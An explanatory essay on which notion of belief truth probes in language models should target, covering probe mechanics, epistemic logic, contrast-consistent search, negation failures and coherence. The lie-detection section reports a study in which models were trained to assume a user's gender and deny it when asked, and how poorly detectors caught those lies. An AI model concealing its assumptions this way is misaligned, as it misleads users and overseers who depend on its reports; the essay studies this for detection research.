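# Which Formal Notion of Belief Truthfulness Probes in Language Models Should Target

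## What a truth probe measures and what belief can mean

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations while the model processes a statement, and returns a score for whether the statement is true. Researchers build such probes because a model's answers don't reliably reflect the information it holds. A model can play a character, repeat a popular error or give a false answer because its training rewarded such answers. Reports of probe results tend to use the words "believes" and "knows". Logicians and philosophers have developed several conflicting definitions of these words, and a probe can satisfy one definition while failing another. The definition a probe should target depends partly on what the probe computes.

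### From a statement to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features if "baseball" came before it. A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's vector for the last token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations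 in LLMs*).

These vectors are called activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer. They fed the model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and read the activation at the closing full stop. Attention only carries information forward, so only that position can draw on the whole sentence.

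A linear probe turns the activation h into a score by multiplying each of its numbers by a weight, adding up the results, adding a constant b and squashing the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps large positive totals to near 1, large negative totals to near 0, and a total of 0 to 0.5. The list of weights w is the truth direction, and an activation's score depends only on its position along w. Poulis and colleagues leave out b and instead subtract the average training activation μ from h, which is equivalent to setting b = −w·μ.

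Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, and let w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If "The city of Paris is in France." produces h = (1.5, 0.5), the total is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the score is σ(2), or about 0.88. If "The city of Paris is in Australia." produces h = (0.2, 1.4), the total is 0.4 − 1.4 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the score is about 0.18.

The weights come from training on labelled examples. The researcher collects statements known to be true or false, labels the true ones 1 and the false ones 0, and runs an algorithm that adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty. In logistic regression, the standard penalty for a score of p is −ln(p) if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. A score of 0.88 gives a penalty of about 0.13 if the label is 1 and about 2.1 if it is 0. The labels record whether each statement is true, not whether the model believes it, so training fits the probe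 to whatever pattern in the activations correlates with those labels.

This is still the usual method. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model behaviour, pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, trains a logistic regression on the last token's activation at each layer, and keeps the layer with the best AUROC.

AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. If we add a true statement with a score of 0.40 and a false one with 0.55 to the two Paris sentences, there are four true–false pairs. The true statement scores higher in three of them (0.88 is above both 0.18 and 0.55, while 0.40 is above only 0.18), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99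 on Qwen 3 8B for probes trained on plain text and applied to statements in a chat format. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly but gives the false ones higher scores. When Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative city sentences and tested it on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia."), the AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10.

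A truth probe's high AUROC might reflect only how the sentences are worded. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this by training classifiers on the wording alone, with no access to a model, using the true/false datasets on which Marks and Tegmark had reported truth directions in 2023. On most of these datasets, the classifiers did little better than chance. When trained on plain and negated sentences about cities and tested on negated Spanish–English translation sentences, the wording classifier got 50% right, while the published probes got 96% and 99%. An exception was the transfer from "larger than" sentences to "smaller than" ones, where the wording classifier got every item wrong and the probe on the smaller of two Llama-2 models got 7% right.

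So probes mostly detect more than surface form, but it does not follow that they detect belief, or even truth. Their training data has to consist of settled, unambiguous facts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on such data, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* acknowledges that its probes may track coherence or likelihood. A better score on the same kind of data cannot show which of these properties a probe detects.

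### Belief as a set of open possibilities

The formal study of belief starts instead with the possibilities that an agent has and has not ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and may or may not contain a dog, which makes four "possible worlds". The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Zoe hears clucking, so she rules out the two worlds without a hen. Two remain possible for her, one with a dog and one without.

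We write "the agent believes φ" as □φ, where □ is the belief operator. It holds when φ is true in every world the agent does not rule out. There is a hen in both of the worlds Zoe does not rule out, so □(there is a hen) holds. There is a dog in only one of them, so □(there is a dog) and □(there is no dog) both fail, and she has no belief either way. Formally, □φ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that wRv, where wRv means that at w the agent considers v possible.

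Whether □ means knowledge or belief depends on which worlds must stay open. Zoe's open worlds include the actual one, so whatever holds in all of them is true. But suppose the clucking comes from a recording and the yard is empty. Zoe has then ruled out the actual world. Every world still open to her contains a hen, so □(there is a hen) still holds even though there is no hen. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard repair for belief, which is to drop the requirement that each world be open from itself, or to require only that some world be open.

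Each such requirement on the worlds matches an axiom, a principle that □ obeys for every φ. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) concisely states several of these matches. Five axioms matter most.

| Axiom | Formula | In plain words | Everyday example | What it asks of the open worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (closure) | □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | Whoever believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, also believes ψ. | Ana believes that today is Sunday and that the library shuts on Sundays, so she believes that it is shut today. | Nothing; it holds in every such model |
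| D (consistency) | □φ → ¬□¬φ | Nobody believes both φ and not-φ. | Ana does not believe both that her train leaves at nine and that it doesn't. | At least one world stays open |
| T (factivity) | □φ → φ | Whatever is known is true. | If Ana knows that the oven is off, the oven is off. | The actual world stays open |
| 4 (positive introspection) | □φ → □□φ | Whoever believes φ believes that they believe it. | Ana thinks the shop is open, and takes herself to think so. | Worlds open from an open world are themselves open |
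| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬□φ → □¬□φ | Whoever does not believe φ believes that they do not. | Ana has no idea who won last night's match, and realises that she has none. | Worlds open from the same world are open from each other |

KD45, the usual logic of belief, combines the axioms K, D, 4 and 5. S4 combines K, T and 4, and S5 combines K, T and 5, from which 4 follows. Both S4 and S5 serve as logics of knowledge, and D follows in each because an agent who knows only truths cannot know two contradictory things. Which of the two fits knowledge better is still disputed. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded the possible-worlds treatment, rejected 5, and S4 is about the closest match to his view. Computer scientists commonly use S5.

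In GL, named after Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, □ means "is provable in this theory", where the theory might be the standard axioms of whole-number arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, GL consists of K plus the axiom □(□φ → φ) → □φ, the formal version of Löb's theorem. Axiom 4 follows from these, but D and T do not. D does not follow because a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Without T, provability is a notion of commitment with no built-in guarantee of truth, even though every theorem of arithmetic happens to be true.

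Combining conditions from different bundles can imply that every belief is knowledge. Suppose that knowledge obeys 5, that belief obeys D, and that agents believe whatever they know. If an agent does not know φ but believes that it does, then by 5 it knows that it does not know φ, and so it also believes this. The two beliefs contradict each other, which D forbids, so any agent who believes that it knows something does know it. If we also assume that agents who believe something believe that they know it, then everything they believe is something they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Kraus and Lehmann in 1986. Anyone who uses "knows" and "believes" interchangeably for a probe's output, but wants to allow for models that are wrong, has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

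A probe gives each sentence a score; it does not list the worlds compatible with the model's beliefs. One can still choose a cut-off, count □φ as holding when φ scores above it, and check which axioms the resulting set of sentences obeys. One can then test axioms K and D by comparing the scores of related sentences, T by comparing the sentences above the cut-off with the facts, and 4 and 5 by scoring sentences about the model's own beliefs.

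### Three things a probe could target

The bundles suggest three candidate targets for a probe.

A provability-like commitment is anything that follows from an agent's starting points by the agent's own rules, whether or not it is true. For a language model, the starting points would be what it learned in training and what the prompt supplies. A true belief is a belief whose content is true, however the agent formed it. Justified knowledge is a true belief that is also well supported or reliably formed, so it is not true by luck. Researchers disagree about how to apply the various definitions of knowledge to language models.

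Consider a model that has read about a small French town, and three sentences that it affirms however one phrases the question.

"The town is in France." Hundreds of independent pages, maps and timetables in the training data agree on this, and it is true.

The statement "The town museum opened in 1931" is based only on a page about a museum with the same name in another town. By coincidence, both museums opened in 1931.

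"The town bridge has five arches." Every page copies a single guidebook whose author miscounted. The bridge has four.

All three sentences count as commitments, since each follows from what the model took in. Only the sentences about the town and the museum count as true beliefs, and only the one about the town counts as justified knowledge. A model can also be committed to sentences it has never processed. If it holds that the town is in France and that France is in Europe, it is committed to the town's being in Europe, whether or not it has computed that conclusion.

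A probe trained on these sentences gets the labels 1, 1 and 0, which follow true belief. If it accurately read the model's commitments, it would score the bridge sentence high, say 0.88, and incur the penalty of 2.13. Training would push it away from what the model holds and towards any other feature of the activations that happened to give the right answer. This seldom shows in practice, because researchers choose facts that the model gets right. All three targets nearly coincide on such facts, so researchers cannot use good performance on them to tell the targets apart.

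Neither truth labels nor the axioms of S4 can separate the museum sentence from the sentence about the town. The compound "□φ and φ" means that the agent believes φ and φ is true. If □ obeys KD45, the compound obeys K, T and 4, the axioms of S4. A lucky true belief therefore satisfies every condition that S4 places on knowledge. The compound fails 5, because the model's belief that the bridge has five arches is false, but the model doesn't believe that it lacks a true belief here. To pick out justified knowledge, a researcher would need labels for how well the training data supports each sentence, and these are much harder to get than truth labels. Accuracy is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for a belief-like representation. They consider requiring that a model's beliefs be reasonable, but settle for accuracy partly because reasonableness is so hard to test.

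### Yes-or-no belief and credence

All of this treats belief as all or nothing. People also hold beliefs to a degree, called a credence, which is a number between 0 and 1. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the sentence "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way." A sensible agent believes neither this sentence nor its negation outright, but gives each a credence of about 0.5.

Credences do not convert neatly into yes-or-no beliefs. Suppose we count φ as believed when its credence passes a threshold, say 0.9, and an agent holds two independent claims at 0.92 each. Its credence that both are true is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85, so it believes each claim but not their conjunction. Axiom K, together with belief in elementary logical truths, requires it to believe the conjunction too. Sensible credences can therefore produce yes-or-no beliefs that break the standard logic of belief, so a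 probe's failure on a closure test at some cut-off does not by itself show that the model is confused.

Researchers can elicit a person's credence in a claim by asking for a number x and paying 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If the person's real credence is c, the expected payment changes with x at the rate 2c − 2x, which is zero only at x = c, so the person maximizes the expected payment by reporting c. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this method doesn't work on a language model, because the model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. This is one of their reasons for looking inside the model.

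It is safer to read a probe's p as the classifier's estimate that a statement with this activation has the label 1 than as the model's credence, even though p is a number between 0 and 1 produced by a probability formula. The estimate is a fact about the probe and its training set, so a poorly fitted probe could give 0.6 for a sentence about which the model is entirely certain. *LUMOS* averages p over the correct answers in its test set and treats the average as a measure of how much knowledge the model's internal states retain. This makes sense for comparing models under one fixed procedure, but reading the average as confidence is questionable. AUROC can't show whether the scores are credences, because it depends only on their order. Halving every score would change every supposed credence but leave the AUROC the same. For a probe to report credences, its scores would have to match the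 model's own uncertainty, and reading them as yes-or-no beliefs requires a justified cut-off.

### Why a lie detector and a fact checker need different targets

On the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. A lie can therefore be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", in which a prisoner tries to mislead the guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, but the comrade has in fact gone there. Conversely, a politician who sincerely reports weapons that do not exist says something false without lying.

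In the bridge example, if the model tells a tourist that the bridge has five arches, a fact checker should flag the answer, but a lie detector should not, because the model believes it. If the model is instructed to mislead the tourist and answers "four", the fact checker should not flag the answer, but on the traditional definition of lying the lie detector should. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would be an excellent fact checker, but as a lie detector it would give the wrong result in both cases. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, scores the two properties separately. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts.

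Some beliefs worth detecting have no truth label. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to assume that the user is a woman, or in other versions a man, and to deny having any idea of the user's gender. When a model trained to assume a woman translated "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it chose the feminine form of "pleased". When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. That answer was a lie only because it conflicted with what the model assumed. A fact checker could not label the assumption itself true or false, because nothing in the conversation settles the user's gender.

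Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Unlike the traditional definition, theirs requires the statement to be false and does not require an intention to deceive. Both definitions require belief, which causes most of the team's difficulty. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe the claim, or may have learned a reflex that involves no belief. The team examined seven families of models that others had trained for deception research and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A lie detector's score on such a model, whether high or low, may therefore be misleading, because the statements counted as lies may not be lies.

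They therefore trained 13 models that stated the hidden belief in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers. On models prompted to lie, two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the 13 models trained to lie, the same three methods scored between 0.50 and 0.65. A second language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favored it because the team had selected for beliefs that show up in that reasoning.

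How much it matters what a probe measures depends on how the probe is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, in which a detector is one auditing tool among several and may pick up anything that correlates with lying, from a strong hope, in which it supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with at least 95% confidence. A probe can fulfill the weak hope even if no one has decided what it measures, but the strong hope requires a definite notion of belief and an independent way to check that the model has the belief in question. Such a check is hard to find, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it asserts is already a form of lie detection.

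## Consistency and why it does not single out belief

Of the five axioms, D is the easiest to test on a probe. We score a sentence and its negation and check that they do not both count as believed. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this check into a way of training a probe, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS needs no truth labels, so in principle it also works on questions nobody can answer yet. It relies on the assumption that truth is consistent across negation and that few other features of a model's activations are. The second part is false, which limits what any consistency test can show about belief.

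### Training a probe without labels

CCS turns each yes-or-no question in a list into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", the pair is "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−). The model processes both texts, and the researcher records an activation for each.

The two activations should differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the difference due to wording, the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of their activations, then does the same for the "No" texts. Both groups now have the same average, so the final word should no longer distinguish them.

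A linear probe then gives each activation a score p, and training adjusts its weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by scoring everything 0.5, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence term, min(p(x+), p(x−))², which is small only if at least one score is near 0.

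Suppose p(x+) = 0.9 and p(x−) = 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If both scores are 0.5, the consistency term is 0 but the confidence term is 0.25, so the loss is 0.25.

To answer a question, the researcher averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which gives 0.85 in the first case, and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. The loss does not determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test questions, so a CCS probe's accuracy on them cannot fall below 50%.

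Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. These averages exclude a sixth model, which had already trained on most of the datasets. In another test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A probe that reads what a model believes, regardless of what it says, should show this pattern.

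### Why any yes-or-no feature fits

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss does not favor truth over any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h has a CCS loss of zero for every such rule.

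- The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- The confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.
- The loss is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so this probe achieves the lowest possible loss.
- Its answer to each question is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h.

The probe is therefore optimal, and all it reports is whether the number of letters is even. (A real probe's scores never quite reach 0 or 1, but they can come very close.)

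The loss is lowest whenever the probe accepts exactly one member of each pair. For 20 questions, there are 2²⁰ ways to do this, or just over a million, and only one gets every answer right.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any trained probe can be made to match any feature g by replacing both of its scores with 1 minus the score wherever its answer differs from g. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term stays at 0.01. The confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original formula rewards scores near 0 and not scores near 1. This asymmetry also gives a probe that scores everything 0.4 a loss of 0.20, lower than the 0.25 for scoring everything 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues removed the asymmetry by taking the smallest of p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). With this correction, the loss in the example is 0.02 both before and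 after the replacement.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, or even that a linear probe can express them. If truth were by far the most prominent feature in the activations, CCS might still find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what happens when other features are present.

They first used the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and film reviews, turning each review into a contrast pair whose texts ended in "positive" and "negative". They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random for each review, to both texts in the pair. CCS's accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data also picked up the added word. A probe trained on labels could still predict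 the sentiment, so the activations still encoded it.

A more realistic version added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion well but the review's sentiment poorly. Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may only detect whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the text, which would give the same results even if the model did not represent what Alice thinks.

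In the next experiment, Alice sorts texts by topic but always avoids the answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism. The examples in the prompt show this habit, but Alice gives no opinion on the text in question, so word matching cannot explain the results. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they still did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer, and so did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. How easily a probe gets distracted therefore depends on the model and the method.

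The Alice results matter more for belief than the random words. A researcher can look out for stray words, but representing what various people think should help a model predict human writing, and a person's opinions are usually about as consistent as the truth is. Farquhar and colleagues expect methods with stricter consistency requirements to have the same problem. They also found that CCS agreed with one standard method more often than the accuracy of the two would predict, even though that method ignores consistency. Much of CCS's success may therefore come from the contrast pairs rather than the consistency requirement.

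### What happens when a sentence contains "not"

Probes trained on labels have no consistency requirement, so any given probe may or may not respect negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained such probes on LLaMA 30B, using true and false statements about topics such as animals, companies and scientific facts. They then negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three late layers of the model.

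| Topic | Accuracy on original statements | Accuracy on negated statements, training without negations | Accuracy on negated statements, training with negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

At one layer, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% on scientific facts to 37% on negated ones. Guessing would have given about 50%, since about half of the negated statements were true. A probe that is right about a statement and wrong about its negation has given both the same verdict, so if the facts that Levinstein and Herrmann negated were typical of the whole set, this probe did so for at least 45% of the pairs. Calling both statements true violates axiom D. Reading such scores as an agent's beliefs would mean attributing contradictions to it on a large scale.

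Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on these sentences and their negations. The loss fell to between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", one of the arbitrary features that the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues allows. Subtracting the averages should have hidden that word, but the reported probes had an extra layer of artificial neurons, so they could pick up differences that remain when two groups have the same average. Linear probes have a related problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the subtraction removes only the most prominent difference within the pairs, and that the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

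Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation for the failures of the labelled probes. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions in the activations. The general direction has true statements on one side whether or not they contain a negation, while the polarity-sensitive direction has true affirmative statements on one side and true negated statements on the other.

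This can reverse a probe's classifications. To see why in a simplified case, suppose each statement has two coordinates, one for each direction, and the polarity-sensitive coordinate is twice as large as the general one.

| Statement | Coordinates (general, polarity-sensitive) | Total with weights (1, 2) | Total with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
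| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

On affirmative statements, both coordinates track truth, but the polarity-sensitive one separates true from false more widely. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will give that coordinate a large weight, as in (1, 2), and will then get every negated statement wrong. This also accounts for the fully inverted rankings that Poulis and colleagues found in some layers. Training on both affirmative and negated statements pushes the weights towards (1, 0), which works for all four.

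Bürger and colleagues built a probe that learns the two directions separately. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum, it classified 94% of simple statements correctly. In scenarios where the model itself lied, it detected 95% of the lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. In the discussion of that summary, the team acknowledges that the general direction may combine other features and could fail on untested kinds of text.

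Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute inconsistency more to the language model than to the probe. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Transfer failed for all six topics on Llama-2-7B, but it succeeded for four on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five on Llama-3.1-70B, and all six on the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. On most of these models, the type of probe made little difference. When the team replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random numbers, the probes' AUROC on animal statements fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes also depended on what the model had learned.

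The trend across models is informative, but "success" here only means an AUROC above 0.5, so a probe at 0.55 would pass while ranking almost half of the true–false pairs wrongly. The failures are also ambiguous. Bao and colleagues trained only on affirmative statements, and according to *Truth is Universal*, such a probe can fail even if the model has a general truth direction. To show that a model lacks one, they would have to train on both affirmative and negated statements and still fail. Levinstein and Herrmann came closer, including some negations in training and still reaching only 53–60% accuracy on scientific facts. But only 550 of their more than 16,000 training statements were negated, so the probe still learned mostly from affirmative ones.

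### Having no belief either way

Axiom D forbids believing both φ and not-φ but allows believing neither. Completeness, written □φ ∨ □¬φ (where ∨ means "or"), requires believing at least one of them, so an agent that was complete about everything would have an opinion on every question. Zoe, who has no belief about whether there is a dog in her yard, is consistent but not complete. The standard logic of belief, KD45, includes D but not completeness.

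CCS builds in both. Burns and colleagues describe the confidence term as a version of the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. But this law is about statements rather than beliefs. Zoe can accept it, and so believe that there either is or is not a dog in the yard (□(φ ∨ ¬φ)), without believing that there is a dog or believing that there isn't one.

Among pairs of scores that add up to 1, the CCS loss is highest at 0.5 and 0.5, even though those are the sensible scores for a sentence the model has no view about, such as "The Milky Way has an even number of stars." Levinstein and Herrmann note that a probe with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 can always reduce its loss, from 0.16 to 0.0001, by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is. They conclude that CCS can at best recover yes-or-no beliefs, not credences. Ordinary labelled training has a milder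 version of this problem, because every label is either 1 or 0 and none represents having no opinion.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third category to true and false. Let P(φ) be the probability of φ given what the model learned in training. A statement is true for the model if P(φ) is at least some threshold ζ, false if P(¬φ) is at least some threshold ξ, and neither if both fall short. With both thresholds at 0.9, a statement with a probability of 0.5 is neither. With both at 0.4, it would be both true and false. Since P(φ) and P(¬φ) add up to 1, no statement can be both as long as ζ + ξ is greater than 1. This is also exactly when some probabilities make a statement neither, so thresholds that rule out contradictions must also allow the model to have no belief about a statement.

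To get examples of "neither", they wrote sentences with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They combined these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their method trains a separate probe to pick out each of the three classes (true, false and neither), then converts the three scores into probabilities. It reads the activations at every token, since a statement's truth may become apparent before the last token.

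For comparison, they let ordinary true/false probes abstain through conformal prediction, which uses examples with known labels to work out which labels are plausible for a new statement. If only one label was plausible, the statement got that label, and otherwise it counted as neither. These probes still often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false. The three-way probe was more accurate and did better on topics outside its training data.

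Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether "true" and "false" are opposite ends of a single line in the activations. They measured the effective rank of the directions for true and false statements, which is 1 if both lie on the same line and at most 2. It averaged 1.93, so the two directions were far from exact opposites. They also moved activations along each probe's truth direction just before the model produced an answer, and compared the effect on the correct answer with the effect on a random one. On a standardized scale, the difference was 0.439 for the three-way probe, 0.411 for the probe from *Truth is Universal*, and 0.155 for a probe that uses the difference between the average true and false activations. The probe from *Truth is Universal* thus influenced the model nearly as much as the three-way probe, although it classified statements less well in these tests.

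These results are good evidence that a single true/false line leaves out something the models represent, but it is less clear that the missing piece is the absence of belief. A probe could detect invented names as unusual strings of letters without detecting anything about the model's opinions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves call for more validation of these sentences as stand-ins for what a model doesn't know. The sentences also fit the threshold definition awkwardly. Someone who has never heard of a medicine should still think it unlikely to treat a randomly chosen disease, because most medicines don't treat most diseases. With P(φ) at 0.01, "Alostat is indicated for candigemia" would count as false, not as neither true nor false. Having no information about a statement is therefore different from giving it a middling probability. A better test would include sentences that use familiar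 words and for which the evidence is evenly balanced, such as the one about the stars.

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how much this choice of categories matters. They train a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else, then change the working definition of truth and measure how far the boundary moves. If it moves a lot, the probe's classifications depend heavily on the researcher's choice of categories.

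### When credences fit together

Credences can easily represent having no opinion, but they must satisfy more than the negation test. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call a set of credences coherent if at least one probability distribution produces all of them. Coherence is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for a belief-like representation.

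Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 that tomorrow will be warm, 0.6 that it will be rainy, and 0.2 that it will be both. Its credences in the three negations are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, so every pair adds up to 1 and the agent passes the negation test. But the probability of "warm or rainy" would have to be 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1, which is impossible.

The traditional way to show what is wrong with such credences is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Consider tickets that pay $1 if the named event happens. The agent should be willing to buy a "warm" ticket for $0.70 and a "rainy" ticket for $0.60, and to sell a "warm and rainy" ticket for $0.20, for a net cost of $1.10. If the day is warm or rainy but not both, the agent collects $1. If it is both, the agent collects $2 and pays out $1. If it is neither, the agent gets nothing. The agent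 therefore loses at least 10 cents whatever the weather. By the Dutch book theorem, such a set of bets exists exactly when the credences are incoherent.

Hess and Levine measure incoherence by the distance from the given credences to the nearest coherent ones. For a single contrast pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the nearest coherent scores are 0.85 and 0.15. If the distance is defined as twice the sum of the squared differences, it is 2 × (0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.01, which equals the consistency term in CCS. The same formula works for any number of related statements. In the weather example, the nearest coherent credences are about 0.67, 0.57 and 0.23, and the distance is about 0.007.

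They propose training probes on whole families of statements at once, using several layers and several phrasings of each statement. The loss would be this measure of incoherence plus a term that discourages indecision. They suggest that if even the best probes remained very incoherent, the model might have no beliefs about those statements, or it might have beliefs that the probes missed.

A loss of this kind would rule out many features that CCS allows. A probe that detects whether a sentence has an even number of letters would fail, because the letter count of "it will be warm and rainy" has nothing to do with whether both parts are true. But coherence only constrains how the statements relate to one another. We can label logically independent statements true or false in any combination, work out the verdicts on all their compounds, and get a coherent result. A probe that reads the opinions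 of a clear-headed but misinformed character would therefore be fully coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which develops coherence tests for the behavior of language models, similarly argues that coherence in a model's choices does not settle which objective explains its behavior, so these tests can only supplement other evidence.

Using coherence as evidence about the model can also be circular. If a researcher trains a probe to produce coherent scores, their coherence is little evidence about the model. Coherence is better evidence when the probe was trained only on truth labels, because that training does not force the scores of related statements to fit together.

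Probabilities that models state in words are often far from coherent. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, collected 517 uncertain claims and wrote a negated, a narrower and a broader version of each. They asked seven models for the probability of each version, and averaged five answers to reduce random variation. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, but averaged across the models, the total was off by more than 5 percentage points in 86% of pairs and by more than 15 points in 64%. For GPT-4o, which they tested on a smaller set, the figures were 82% and 46%. A narrower claim should be less likely than the original, but the models gave it a lower probability only 58% of the time. They gave the broader version a higher probability 72% of the time. Asking the models to reason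 step by step barely changed the averages.

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones generally did better, so current models may be considerably more coherent. The study also measures what models report, and a model could have coherent internal credences but be bad at putting them into numbers. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) compares the probabilities that models report in diagnosis problems with the actions they choose, and derives conditions under which the reported probabilities cannot be the model's real beliefs. Incoherence does not rule out belief, either. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* finds that the models' errors resemble the systematic errors that people make, so a probe target that required perfect coherence would exclude people's beliefs too.

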